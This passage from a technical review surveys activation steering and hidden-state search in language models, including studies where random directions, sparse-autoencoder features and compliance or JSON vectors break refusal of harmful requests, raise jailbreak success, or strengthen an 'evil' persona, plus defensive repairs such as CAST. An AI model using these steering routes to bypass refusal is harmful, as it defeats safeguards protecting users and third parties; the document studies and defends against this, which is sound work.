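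Yuan and colleagues also found that a reward model can be unreliable on unaltered text. On 200 competition mathematics problems, increasing N from 8 to 64 raised the best-of-N reward from 4.84 to 7.41, but accuracy fell from 19.5% to 16.0%. The drop could be chance, but accuracy did not visibly improve with the higher reward. SEA reached a reward of 10.83 and an accuracy of 32.0%, compared with the original model's accuracy of 27.5%.

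*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) changes the same last-layer states as RE-Control but works without a value function or gradients. The method adds Gaussian noise to the states, scores the finished responses and moves the average of the noise towards the samples that scored well. A KL penalty discourages large shifts in that average. If the noise has variance σ² and average u_t, the penalty equals ‖u_t‖²/(2σ²) summed over the tokens, which is a multiple of RE-Control's squared-length penalty. The method reached higher rewards than RE-Control and used fewer samples than best-of-N. However, it optimizes the reward directly, so a higher reward does not by itself show that the answers are better.

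### LatentSeek and the value of knowing when to stop

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, use hidden-state search to solve mathematics problems. Their method, LatentSeek, first has the model write an ordinary solution. It then changes the last-layer states for the first part of that solution, for example 20% of the tokens, decodes them into new tokens and lets the model write the rest normally. The model rates its own solution with a reward R between −1 and 0. The update for each state z_t is

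z_t ← z_t + ηR · ∇log p(x_t|z_t),

where x_t is the current token and η is the step size. The search stops when R exceeds a threshold or after about ten rounds. These limits and the short editable section are the only restraints.

LatentSeek raised average accuracy across five models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 73.4% to 83.3% with one answer format and from 61.6% to 77.2% with another. Adding random noise to the hidden states once, without searching, barely changed accuracy.

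The method follows a gradient, but the reward does little to set its direction. R is never positive, so every update makes the current tokens less likely, and a better rating only makes the push weaker. The reward probably helps mainly by determining when the search stops. Two of the paper's experiments support this. With a constant reward of −1, nothing stopped the search early, and accuracy in the second format was only 63.0%. With a perfect reward, which is 0 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, the updates are the same as with the constant reward until the correct answer appears. Yet the perfect reward beat the model's own ratings by an average of 10.7 points across all the tests.

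Li and colleagues also measured how reliable the self-rating was on solutions the search had explored. On GSM8K, it agreed with the true answer about 83% of the time. This measurement is useful because it covers outputs of the optimization and not just ordinary text, but it does not show how the errors relate to the distance the states had moved.

Some of LatentSeek's correct solutions begin with garbled phrases such as "down step two andLet". The researchers conclude that the best reasoning for a language model does not have to resemble human reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the altered states decode badly and the model recovers when it resumes generating normally.

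### Searching in the middle layers

A change in a middle layer passes through the rest of the network, so the later layers have to process an unusual state. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, make such changes to get models without special reasoning training to work through problems step by step. They trained a classifier f on hidden states from answers with and without explicit reasoning. For a state h that starts at h₀, the search maximizes

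log f(h) − (λ/2)‖h − h₀‖²,

with a little random noise in each update. It stops when f exceeds a threshold, normally 0.9. The method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 11.3% to 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for a steering vector built from a linear classifier. Stronger versions of that vector lowered accuracy below the unsteered model's and severely damaged the text.

Raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 13.6% to 18.2%. Raising it further to 0.99 added only 0.2 points, while the text continued to become slightly less natural, as measured by perplexity.

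Raising the penalty weight λ kept the states closer to where they started, but language quality and accuracy both fell once λ exceeded 0.01. This is puzzling because a stronger penalty should have protected quality if distance from the original state determined it. One possible reason is that the penalty kept the classifier from reaching its threshold, so the search ran longer and added more noise.

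Wang and colleagues tracked the classifier's output and the distance from h₀, but not how often the classifier was right at each distance. Kong's and Ashrafi's teams also trained a scorer on hidden states, and they did not report its error at different distances either. It is reasonable to expect larger errors at greater distances, but these papers do not show how quickly the errors grow.

*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen et al., 2026) adapts LatentSeek by inserting extra vectors between the prompt and the answer at a middle layer. Every later token can attend to these vectors, so the reward-weighted gradient includes their effect on the whole answer. The method averaged 64.5% accuracy over five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats. An ordinary written solution averaged 57.9%, LatentSeek about 60.8%, and taking the most common answer from several sampled solutions 62.1%.

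Moving the inserted vectors in random directions also helped. On three of the models, this gave an average accuracy of 60.6% with one answer format, compared with about 56% for an ordinary solution and 64% for the full method. The later layers evidently still worked well enough to solve problems after these random changes. The method's step size also made little difference. Accuracy on a set of competition problems stayed between 51.4% and 53.8% when the step size varied from 0.4 to 1.6 times its usual value.

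Researchers can also search for a steering vector without a scorer. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) trained vectors of fixed length at an early layer to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. For a short vector v, the change is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the later layer responds to small changes at the early layer. In that case, the search finds the direction that J stretches most.

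The evidence is mixed on whether such vectors take the model off the manifold. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations usually grew more in the following layers than artificial ones, so a vector with a large effect on later layers may point in a direction that the model normally uses. But Azizi and colleagues found that small components along the directions to which the output is most sensitive can disrupt steering. Fixing the vector's length does not ensure that the model stays on the manifold, because length is a poor guide to how unusual an activation is.

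### Drift while training a model to reason in vectors

In latent reasoning, a model replaces its written chain of thought with continuous vectors that it feeds back to itself. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) describes a way to train such models by reinforcement learning. Each vector, or latent token, is a weighted average of the embeddings of the most likely next tokens. For each problem, the model makes several attempts with random noise in those averaging weights, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A fixed rule checks the final answer, so there is no learned scorer to exploit.

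Training was still unstable. According to the paper, one cause is that the noise can push the model off the valid latent manifold, into unfamiliar states from which it never finishes its answer. The method therefore starts from a model that has already learned latent reasoning from examples, and ignores any attempt that reaches the length limit. A KL penalty also keeps the model close to a reference version.

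The evidence for drift is indirect, because the paper infers it from unfinished answers and does not measure distance from the manifold. Models that reason in ordinary text can also get stuck and run on, so unfinished answers do not necessarily indicate drift. There is also a limit to how far the noise can move a latent token. Each token is a weighted average of real embeddings, with positive weights that add up to 1, so it always lies between them and is never longer than the longest one. Any drift in the latent tokens must therefore consist of unusual mixtures of real embeddings.

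The paper also identifies a flaw in the update rule of an earlier method. The update to each weight is proportional to

A(1 − e^(−Δ)),

where A is positive for a better-than-average attempt and Δ is the noise added to that weight's log probability. If Δ is negative, a successful attempt lowers the weight when it should raise it. The standard Gumbel noise used for exploration is negative about 37% of the time. *Latent-GRPO* shifts the noise so that it is always positive.

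When several attempts succeed with different first steps, reinforcing all of them can average those steps into one that leads to none of the solutions. The method therefore reinforces the first latent token of only one successful attempt.

On four difficult benchmarks, the full method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 27.0% to 41.7%. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 37.5% and used reasoning more than three times as long. Training collapsed without the shift in the noise and became less stable without the first-token rule. The main ablations did not remove the rule that ignores unfinished attempts, so they do not show how much of the instability came from drift.

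## Refusal when a model is steered towards something harmless

Several teams have found that a steered model may write fluently but answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse, even when the steering vector represents something unrelated to safety, such as a language or an output format. There are two main explanations. Steering may push the model into unusual states that its safety training never covered, or it may make a harmful request resemble an ordinary harmless one.

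### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single direction in activation space. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) compute this refusal direction, r, by averaging the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracting the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. They compute a candidate for each layer and set of prompts, then keep the one that controls refusal best on separate prompts. Adding r to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing their component along r makes it answer harmful ones.

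If refusal depended on nothing else, the side effects of steering would be easy to predict. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1, and suppose the model refuses whenever the projection r̂·h of its activation h exceeds a threshold. Steering with αv changes that projection to

r̂·h + α(r̂·v).

If α is positive, steering with a vector v for which r̂·v is negative would move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones and weaken refusal. Reversing v would strengthen refusal, and a vector perpendicular to r would have no effect on it. The steered activations could end up among the natural activations of harmless requests, so refusal could fail without the activations leaving the manifold.

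The other explanation is that steering disrupts the model's behavior in general, including refusal. Safety training shapes how the model responds to natural activations, but may not constrain how it responds to others. A strong push in almost any direction could then break refusal, regardless of its sign or how little it overlaps with r.

### Random directions

Random vectors are a natural test of the disruption explanation, because they have no intended meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Rogue Scalpel* to steer chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark with ten categories of harm. Without steering, the models refused every request.

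The researchers set the steering strength between 0.25 and 2 times the average activation norm and steered both the prompt and the answer. Another language model classified each answer as harmful or safe, counting incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. People checked 100 answers classified as harmful and agreed on 94.

The team first tried 1,000 random directions on a single request. Falcon3 7B's compliance peaked at 3%, at a steering strength of 0.75. Stronger steering made it less compliant because its answers stopped making sense. Llama 3.1 8B was more robust to weak steering but complied 18% of the time at a strength of 2. Steering affected Llama most in the middle layers and much less in the late layers.

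For the full set of requests, the researchers chose steering strengths that barely affected general ability. At a strength of 0.75, Llama 3.1 8B lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They paired each of the 100 requests with 1,000 random directions. The harmful compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content and economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception.

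Korznikov's team summarizes the increase as going from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and the request. The first version of the paper gave 2–27%. Llama exceeded the revised range at a strength of 2. Like other steering results, these rates do not show that a prompt alone could get the same answers.

### Features with harmless labels

Sparse autoencoder features are a more realistic test, because people choose them for their apparent meaning. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from an autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, again at a strength of 0.75. Harmful compliance averaged 4.6%, the same as for random directions. But they had applied the random directions at a middle layer, where Llama is more vulnerable. When they tested both on a single request at the same layer and strength, the features caused harmful compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than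 the random directions.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests. The number that made it comply with at least five is 353 in the paper's text but 668 in a figure caption. The lower number is more plausible, because 387 of 1,000 random directions did so in the same model, and their average compliance rate was the same as the features'.

The labels did not help identify dangerous features. One of the most effective features represented "brand identity", and another represented verbs that express possibility. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. The team also used the brand identity feature through a public steering service with its default settings. The model sometimes provided the harmful content after a disclaimer and sometimes presented it as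 fiction.

Testing features on a few requests would not reliably find the dangerous ones either. Even the most harmful feature broke refusal on only 35 of the 100 requests. A feature that broke refusal on a request from one category was often hardly more likely than average to do so on a request from another.

### Steering for a useful purpose

Developers normally steer with vectors built for a particular purpose, not with randomly chosen features. Xiong, He and colleagues (*Steering Externalities*, 2026) tested two such vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One vector made the models more willing to answer. The team built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer. The other vector made the models write in JSON, a structured data format. The team built it from prompts with and without an instruction to use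 JSON.

As intended, the compliance vector reduced Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the model's share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both also increased compliance with the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another safety benchmark. In the February 2026 preprint, the compliance vector raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2.

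Steering also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. One automated method succeeded on Llama 2 in 77% of cases without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other methods also became more successful, but the team tested those methods on only 50 requests, so a change of 4 percentage points is two answers.

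A vector can also make a model safer. Li and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the harmful compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with one of two simple jailbreaks, the change ranged from a 57-point increase to a 50-point decrease.

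It was hard to guess from a vector's meaning whether steering with it would make the models refuse more or less often. Steering towards sycophancy generally made them more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, or towards coordinating with other AI systems, made them refuse more often.

Over-refusal steering is meant to stop a model from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, compared five methods on four models. In the main comparison, every method was also designed to preserve the refusal of harmful requests. Four added examples of correct refusals to their training data. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, first made its steering vector perpendicular to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

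Most of the methods reduced over-refusal with little loss of general ability. The table shows the share of safe answers without steering, followed by the range of percentage-point changes across the five methods.

| Model | Safe on plain harmful requests | Change | Safe under jailbreaks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
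| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Most of the changes were small on plain requests, so an ordinary safety test would have missed most of the damage. Every method made every model less safe under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé also give these losses in relative terms, which makes them look larger. For Llama 3.1 8B, a fall of 30 percentage points from 55% is a relative loss of 55%.

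Steering can also unintentionally change behaviours other than refusal. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) covers nine aspects of safety with 18 datasets, and tests five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every method had substantial side effects. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, declining by up to 76%. Steering a model to stop refusing often worsened its moral judgement, by up to 26%. Steering intended to affect hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another. Overlap with the refusal direction alone is unlikely to explain such varied effects.

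### Evidence for overlap with refusal

The best evidence that overlap matters comes from difference-of-means vectors. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured its cosine with the refusal direction and how quickly harmful compliance changed with steering strength. Under one of their jailbreaks, these two measures had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models. Harmful compliance rose with vectors that pointed away from refusal and fell with those that pointed towards it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, a cosine lower by 0.1 went with harmful compliance rising about 12.5 percentage points more per unit of strength. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

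These correlations are strong, but they come from only about nine vectors per model, judging from the reported p-values. The relationship was steeper in larger models, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity to overlap with refusal. But they did not scale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors may explain some of the difference.

A vector that moves activations towards refusal should also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased these refusals, while the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced them. Steering would be unlikely to increase refusals if it only damaged the refusal mechanism.

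Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map, to compare layer 30 activations for harmful and harmless requests. After steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side of the map with the compliance vector, and 58.2% with the JSON vector. This is weak evidence that the steered activations reached an ordinary region, because t-SNE can distort distances and a point can cross a boundary without landing near any natural activation.

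The compliance vector is also a poor test of the overlap explanation, because it is a refusal vector with its sign reversed and is almost bound to weaken refusal. The JSON vector is more informative. Its strength varies from token to token, according to

h′ = h + (z̄ − u·h)u,

where u is the JSON direction with length 1 and z̄ is the average projection of activations on u for prompts that ask for JSON. After this change, the projection u·h′ is exactly z̄. The activation therefore has a typical value along the steering direction, and refusal still weakens. However, that value may be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation, since ordinary requests for JSON are rarely harmful.

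Jailbreak prompts can make a model comply with harmful requests without any steering. Goyal and Daumé compared activations in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. If a jailbreak has already moved a request towards the harmless region, a little steering may be enough to make the model comply. This would explain why over-refusal steering reduced refusal of harmful requests mostly under jailbreaks. However, two directions are only a small part of the activation, and the requests may differ more along others.

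### Evidence for disruption

The results for random directions are much harder to explain by overlap. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and r is typically about 0.016, and it is as likely to be positive as negative. At a strength of 0.75, steering therefore moves the activation along r by only about 1% of its length. Other researchers have found that several directions contribute to refusal, but even if there were ten, a random vector would have only about 5% of its length in the space they span.

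Sparse autoencoder features had similarly small overlaps with the refusal direction r. Korznikov and colleagues report that the 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of 0.027 with r. The seven most harmful had cosines from −0.022 to 0.024, about what one would expect of random directions. Simple overlap with r therefore does not explain why these features broke refusal. If it did, features that broke refusal on one request should also have done so on many others.

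However, near-zero overlap at the steered layer does not rule out an effect on refusal later in the network. Later layers are nonlinear, so a push perpendicular to r in one layer can move activations along the refusal direction in another. Measuring how far random steering moves activations along the refusal direction in each later layer would test this, but Korznikov's team compared the directions only by their cosine.

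One of the team's results suggests that the successful random directions share something. The researchers averaged several directions that had each broken refusal on the same request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. It caused harmful compliance about four times as often as ordinary random directions, on average across models, though it worked poorly on one Qwen model. Averaging cancels the parts that differ between directions and preserves what they share, so a common component too small to notice in any single direction can become important in the average. If the directions broke refusal only by disrupting the model in unrelated ways, their average should have worked no better than a new random direction.

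Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector tests the overlap explanation more directly. Li and colleagues replaced each vector v with

v − (r̂·v)r̂,

which is perpendicular to r. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 15–25%. Most of the effect therefore did not require direct overlap with r, despite the strong correlation. A likely reason is that vectors that overlap with r also overlap with other directions that affect refusal, so the cosine with r predicts the total effect while accounting for only part of it. Partial orthogonalization had the same limitation in the Maryland study. It made its vector perpendicular to a refusal direction but still reduced Llama 3.1 8B's safety under jailbreaks by 25 points.

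Reversing a vector's sign helps to distinguish the explanations further. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models in both directions with vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by people), power-seeking and self-awareness. In two Qwen models, positive steering generally increased harmful compliance and negative steering reduced it, as overlap predicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering in either direction often increased it. For example, under one jailbreak, the power-seeking vector raised harmful compliance by 21.0 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 20.7 points at −1.5.

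Projection onto one refusal direction cannot explain this symmetry, because if a push one way weakens refusal, the opposite push should strengthen it. The result resembles the effect of the sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues found, where the model's response has the same curvature for a movement and its opposite. Llama was also the model in which random directions and autoencoder features broke refusal despite having almost no overlap with r.

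Llama kept nearly all of its MMLU accuracy under random steering, so this disruption is not a general breakdown of the model, although multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of long answers. Strong steering can also leave a model unable to give a harmful answer. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, using a vector from a model trained to write insecure code. They subtracted the original model's average activations from those of the trained model and added the difference to the original model's activations. As they increased the strength, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent first rose, then fell as the text degenerated. The vector came from unsafe training, so the experiment did not test harmless steering, but Falcon's compliance also rose and then fell as steering in random directions grew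 stronger.

The evidence therefore supports overlap for many difference-of-means vectors, and some form of disruption for random directions, autoencoder features and part of Llama's behaviour. It does not establish that the disruption happens off the manifold, because none of these studies measured how far the steered activations were from natural ones. The disruption could also occur because a model is very sensitive to changes within the natural range.

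### Removing the component that weakens refusal

Since removing the known refusal direction repairs only part of the damage, Li and Kasneci search for a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, learns a direction d of length 1 for each steering vector and replaces v with

v* = v − (d·v)d,

rescaled to the original length of v. The language model's weights do not change.

To find d, the method compares how likely the steered and unsteered models are to produce words typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The safety loss is

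Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over these words, p is the unsteered model's probability of each word and q is the steered model's. The method averages this over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answers to harmful requests. The loss is large if steering makes likely refusal words less likely. It can become negative if steering makes them more likely, so the search may strengthen refusal beyond its original level.

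Minimizing this loss alone would favour a model that refuses everything, so CAST adds two constraints. On prompts that bring out the intended trait, the output distribution must stay close to the one the original vector produces. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusal words must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. Each constraint has a penalty weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls once it is met, so the researchers only have to set the tolerances.

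The table gives harmful compliance rates at a steering strength of 1, averaged over the three traits and seven types of prompt. The rate for the worst combination of trait and prompt type is in brackets. One type of prompt was the plain request, and the other six were jailbreaks, three of which CAST had not used in training.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
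|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

CAST reduced harmful compliance below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and almost to that level in Llama. It also worked at three times the training strength or more. Li and Kasneci report that harmful compliance never exceeded the unsteered level by more than 5 points, but this figure is an average over the three traits. For corrigibility alone, Llama's rate under one jailbreak at a strength of 1.5 was 12.5 points above the unsteered level, compared with 47.2 points above it with the original vector.

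The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effects. On average, they changed the target behaviour 105% as much as the originals in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. False refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed. On harmless questions designed to sound dangerous, false refusals rose to at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions usually stayed within a few points of those with the original vectors.

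This result depended on the constraints. With Llama's corrigibility vector, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13.2 points. Dropping both constraints raised them by 50.4 points and reversed the intended effect, because the model refused so many questions. Harmful compliance fell only slightly, from 1.6 points above the unsteered rate to 0.7 points below it.

Removing more than one direction did not give a better balance between harmful compliance and the vector's effect on behaviour. For Qwen 7B and the power-seeking vector, removing one direction left harmful compliance 6.8 points below the unsteered level and kept the full effect on behaviour. Removing two lowered compliance by another 1.9 points but halved the effect. Removing eight was slightly worse than removing one on both measures.

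Li and Kasneci conclude that a separable part of the steering vector causes the damage to safety. The Llama results fit this well, because the repaired vectors brought harmful compliance close to its unsteered level for both positive and negative steering. The Qwen 7B results are harder to interpret. Removing a harmful part should at best return harmful compliance to its unsteered level, but the repaired vectors lowered it well below that.

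CAST can do more than take away what was already in the vector. With a suitable choice of d, v* can point in any direction less than 90 degrees from v. Suppose v has length 1 and is perpendicular to r, so it has no refusal component at all. If d is 0.2v − 0.98r̂, then d·v is 0.2, and "removing" d gives

v − 0.2(0.2v − 0.98r̂) ≈ 0.96v + 0.2r̂.

The new vector pushes the model towards refusal, which the constraints limit but do not forbid. A simple push towards refusal is not the whole explanation, because reversing its sign should weaken refusal. But under one jailbreak, Qwen 7B's harmful compliance fell with the repaired vectors at both signs, by 15 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 31 points at −1.5.

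The repaired vector is as long as the original but causes much less harmful compliance, so distance alone cannot explain the damage, as with the sharp directions. Li and Kasneci did not measure how much natural activations vary along the component they removed, so the repair does not show whether that component pushed activations off the manifold.

The learned directions for different traits had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another, so they partly overlap. The researchers averaged the three directions for Qwen 7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector not used in training. This cut the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 to 4.7 points, whereas a direction learned for that vector brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. CAST also worked on a vector for shorter answers, which has little to do with safety but had raised harmful compliance by 8 points. The repaired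 vector shortened answers just as much and brought compliance 12.3 points below the unsteered level.

For the best result, each new vector needs its own optimization, which takes about 90 minutes on one A100 GPU for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. CAST changes the vector once and then adds it to every activation, whereas steering with null-space methods leaves chosen activations almost unchanged by design.

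## Methods that keep steered activations near natural ones

If steering does damage by moving activations off the manifold, keeping them close to natural ones should prevent that damage. Researchers have tried pulling steered activations back towards the natural distribution, limiting how far steering can move them, and training the intervention to produce good text without measuring distance. Most of these methods make steered text more fluent, but few teams checked whether their method preserves refusal, and one method made harmful behaviour stronger.

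### A diffusion model of activations

The most direct approach is to train a generative model on natural activations. Luo and colleagues did this with a diffusion model they call the Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They ran Llama models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and recorded one billion residual-stream activations at a middle layer (layer 7 of Llama 1B and layer 15 of Llama 8B). They then used flow matching to train the GLP to turn noise into such activations. The GLP has no attention layers because it treats the activation at each token as a separate example. For Llama 1B, they trained four versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, the largest of which is bigger than Llama 1B itself. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU.

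The team used the GLP to generate 50,000 activations from pure noise and compared them with real ones. On Llama 1B, the Fréchet distance fell from 0.68 for the smallest GLP to 0.53 for the largest. SAE reconstructions had a distance of 1.99, even though they start from real activations. Two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. With the distance between two real samples subtracted from both, the GLP's distance is 82% lower than the SAE's on Llama 1B but only 23% lower on Llama 8B. These figures describe newly generated activations, not steered ones that the GLP has corrected.

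The GLP improves predictably with size and training. Its error falls toward an estimated floor, and halving the remaining distance to that floor takes about 60 times as much computation. Steering results on Llama 1B improved as the error fell.

### Adding noise to a steered activation and removing it

The correction takes a steered activation and rescales each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then mixes the result x with Gaussian noise ε:

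z = (1 − t)x + tε, with t = 0.5.

Starting from z, the GLP follows its predicted velocity down to t = 0 in 20 steps, and then the algorithm restores the original scale. The idea comes from SDEdit, which turns a crude edit of a picture into a realistic image. A larger starting t allows the GLP to correct the activation more but also erases more of the activation's content.

The procedure does little harm to activations that need no correction. When Luo's team applied it to natural activations in Llama 8B, the model's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the SAE. In the chat version of the model, which the GLP had not trained on, the loss rose by 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the SAE.

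The researchers describe the correction as a projection onto the manifold, but a Gaussian example suggests that it is only partial. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of σ along some direction (in the rescaled coordinates), and steering moves an activation a distance d along it. A perfect denoiser starting at t = 0.5 would leave an average displacement of

d · σ/√(1 + σ²).

If σ is 3, 95% of the displacement remains, and if σ is 0.1, only 10% does. The correction therefore mostly removes movement in directions along which natural activations hardly vary. This could help with the sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues found, if they are among these. But if σ is 1 and steering moves the activation by 48, the corrected activation is still 34 standard deviations from the mean. A real denoiser would also have had no training examples that extreme, so it might predict poorly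 there. Luo's team did not measure how close the corrected activations were to natural ones.

### Greater fluency and a stronger "evil" persona

To test the correction, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen SAE features and had a language model rate each answer for fluency and for how well it matched the feature's label. At equal fluency, the corrected answers matched the label better. The same was true for steering towards positive or negative sentiment. The team reports these results mainly as curves and gives no single number for the gain. On Llama 1B, the correction helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the average activation.

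For positive sentiment, steering with the correction at 1.6 times the average activation norm gave the same fluency as steering without it at 1.2 times the norm. In one example at these settings, the uncorrected model kept repeating one sentence, while the corrected one continued the story normally.

The team also steered the chat version of Llama 8B towards three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. At equal fluency, the correction strengthened all three. For the evil persona, the uncorrected model at a steering strength of 2.0 and the corrected model at 3.0 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. When asked about privacy, the uncorrected model produced rambling text about its supreme knowledge, while the corrected model produced text that gloated over the user's helplessness and described how it would exploit every move.

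Activations can look natural and still be unsafe. Web text includes cruel characters and threats, and the activations a language model produces when processing that text are as natural as any others. Training a model to make activations look natural therefore does not train it to remove cruelty from them.

The corrected model was also steered more strongly, so the example does not show that the correction itself adds malice. The correction did weaken a practical limit on harmful steering, since a model that writes nonsense cannot express a persona well. However, a fluency of 34 is still low, and both answers were partly incoherent. Luo's team considers the safety risks minimal because the GLP generates only activations, but the team did not test the effect on refusal, jailbreaks or general ability.

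### Choosing the strength for each activation

A cheaper approach is to keep the ordinary steering vector and reduce its strength where it would push too far. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the strength separately at each layer and token. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance of an activation x from this group is the Mahalanobis distance,

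d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

which measures movement along each direction relative to the natural spread in that direction. In-Distribution Steering (IDS) uses the largest α for which

d(h + αv) ≤ ε,

where ε is the distance within which 95% of the example activations lie. The squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so the quadratic formula gives the answer without a search.

IDS does not guarantee that activations stay in distribution. If no strength brings the activation within ε, IDS uses the strength that brings it closest. It also computes the distance only in the few directions that together account for 40% of the variance, because covariances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. It therefore does not limit movement in the other directions, including those with the least natural variation, where even a small push would be unusual. The examples come from the last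 token of each prompt, but IDS also steers later tokens.

Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is the share of undesired answers that steering corrects. If steering makes the model worse, the score is negative and gives the share of desired answers lost. On three tasks with full written answers, IDS averaged about 0.55 across the models, compared with 0.32 for a fixed steering strength of 1. Text steered with IDS was slightly less natural, with an average perplexity of 4.7, compared with 4.3 for the fixed strength. MERA, a method that sets the strength with a linear classifier, averaged 0.18 and had a perplexity of 7.7.

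In one example, the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B to answer a request for help getting prescription amphetamines. The model repeated fragments of words when steered with MERA but gave coherent advice when steered with IDS. As with the evil persona, the method that preserved fluency led to the more harmful answer.

IDS does not reliably protect a model's knowledge either. On a task that steered models towards correct MMLU answers, IDS cut Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about half (a score of −0.49), whereas a fixed strength of 1 raised it slightly. The distance limit was based on prompts that the model had answered correctly, so staying within it was not enough to make the model's answers correct.

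IDS needs little extra computation while the model runs, but each behaviour requires its own set of examples. The limit on how far activations can move from those examples also has to be neither too tight nor too loose. Loosening it slightly tended to make steering more effective, as weaker constraints did in the search over hidden states.

### Clamping the projection and keeping the length fixed

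Some methods limit only a single number. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combine two such limits with a method that steers only some of the tokens. At each token, the steered activation is

h′ = h + mαv,

where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The vector v has length 1 and combines ten sparse autoencoder features.

The first limit rescales the steered activation to its original length:

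h′ ← h′ · ‖h‖/‖h′‖.

If h is perpendicular to v, this rotates h towards v by an angle whose tangent is α/‖h‖. A strength of 0.75 times the norm of h rotates it by 37 degrees, and doubling the strength increases the angle only to 56 degrees. No strength can rotate it by more than 90 degrees, so very strong steering has less effect than it would without the limit.

An activation can have a natural length and still fall outside the data distribution. Vogels and colleagues cite evidence that rotating activations can work better than adding a vector, but they note that rotation does not guarantee that the result stays within the distribution.

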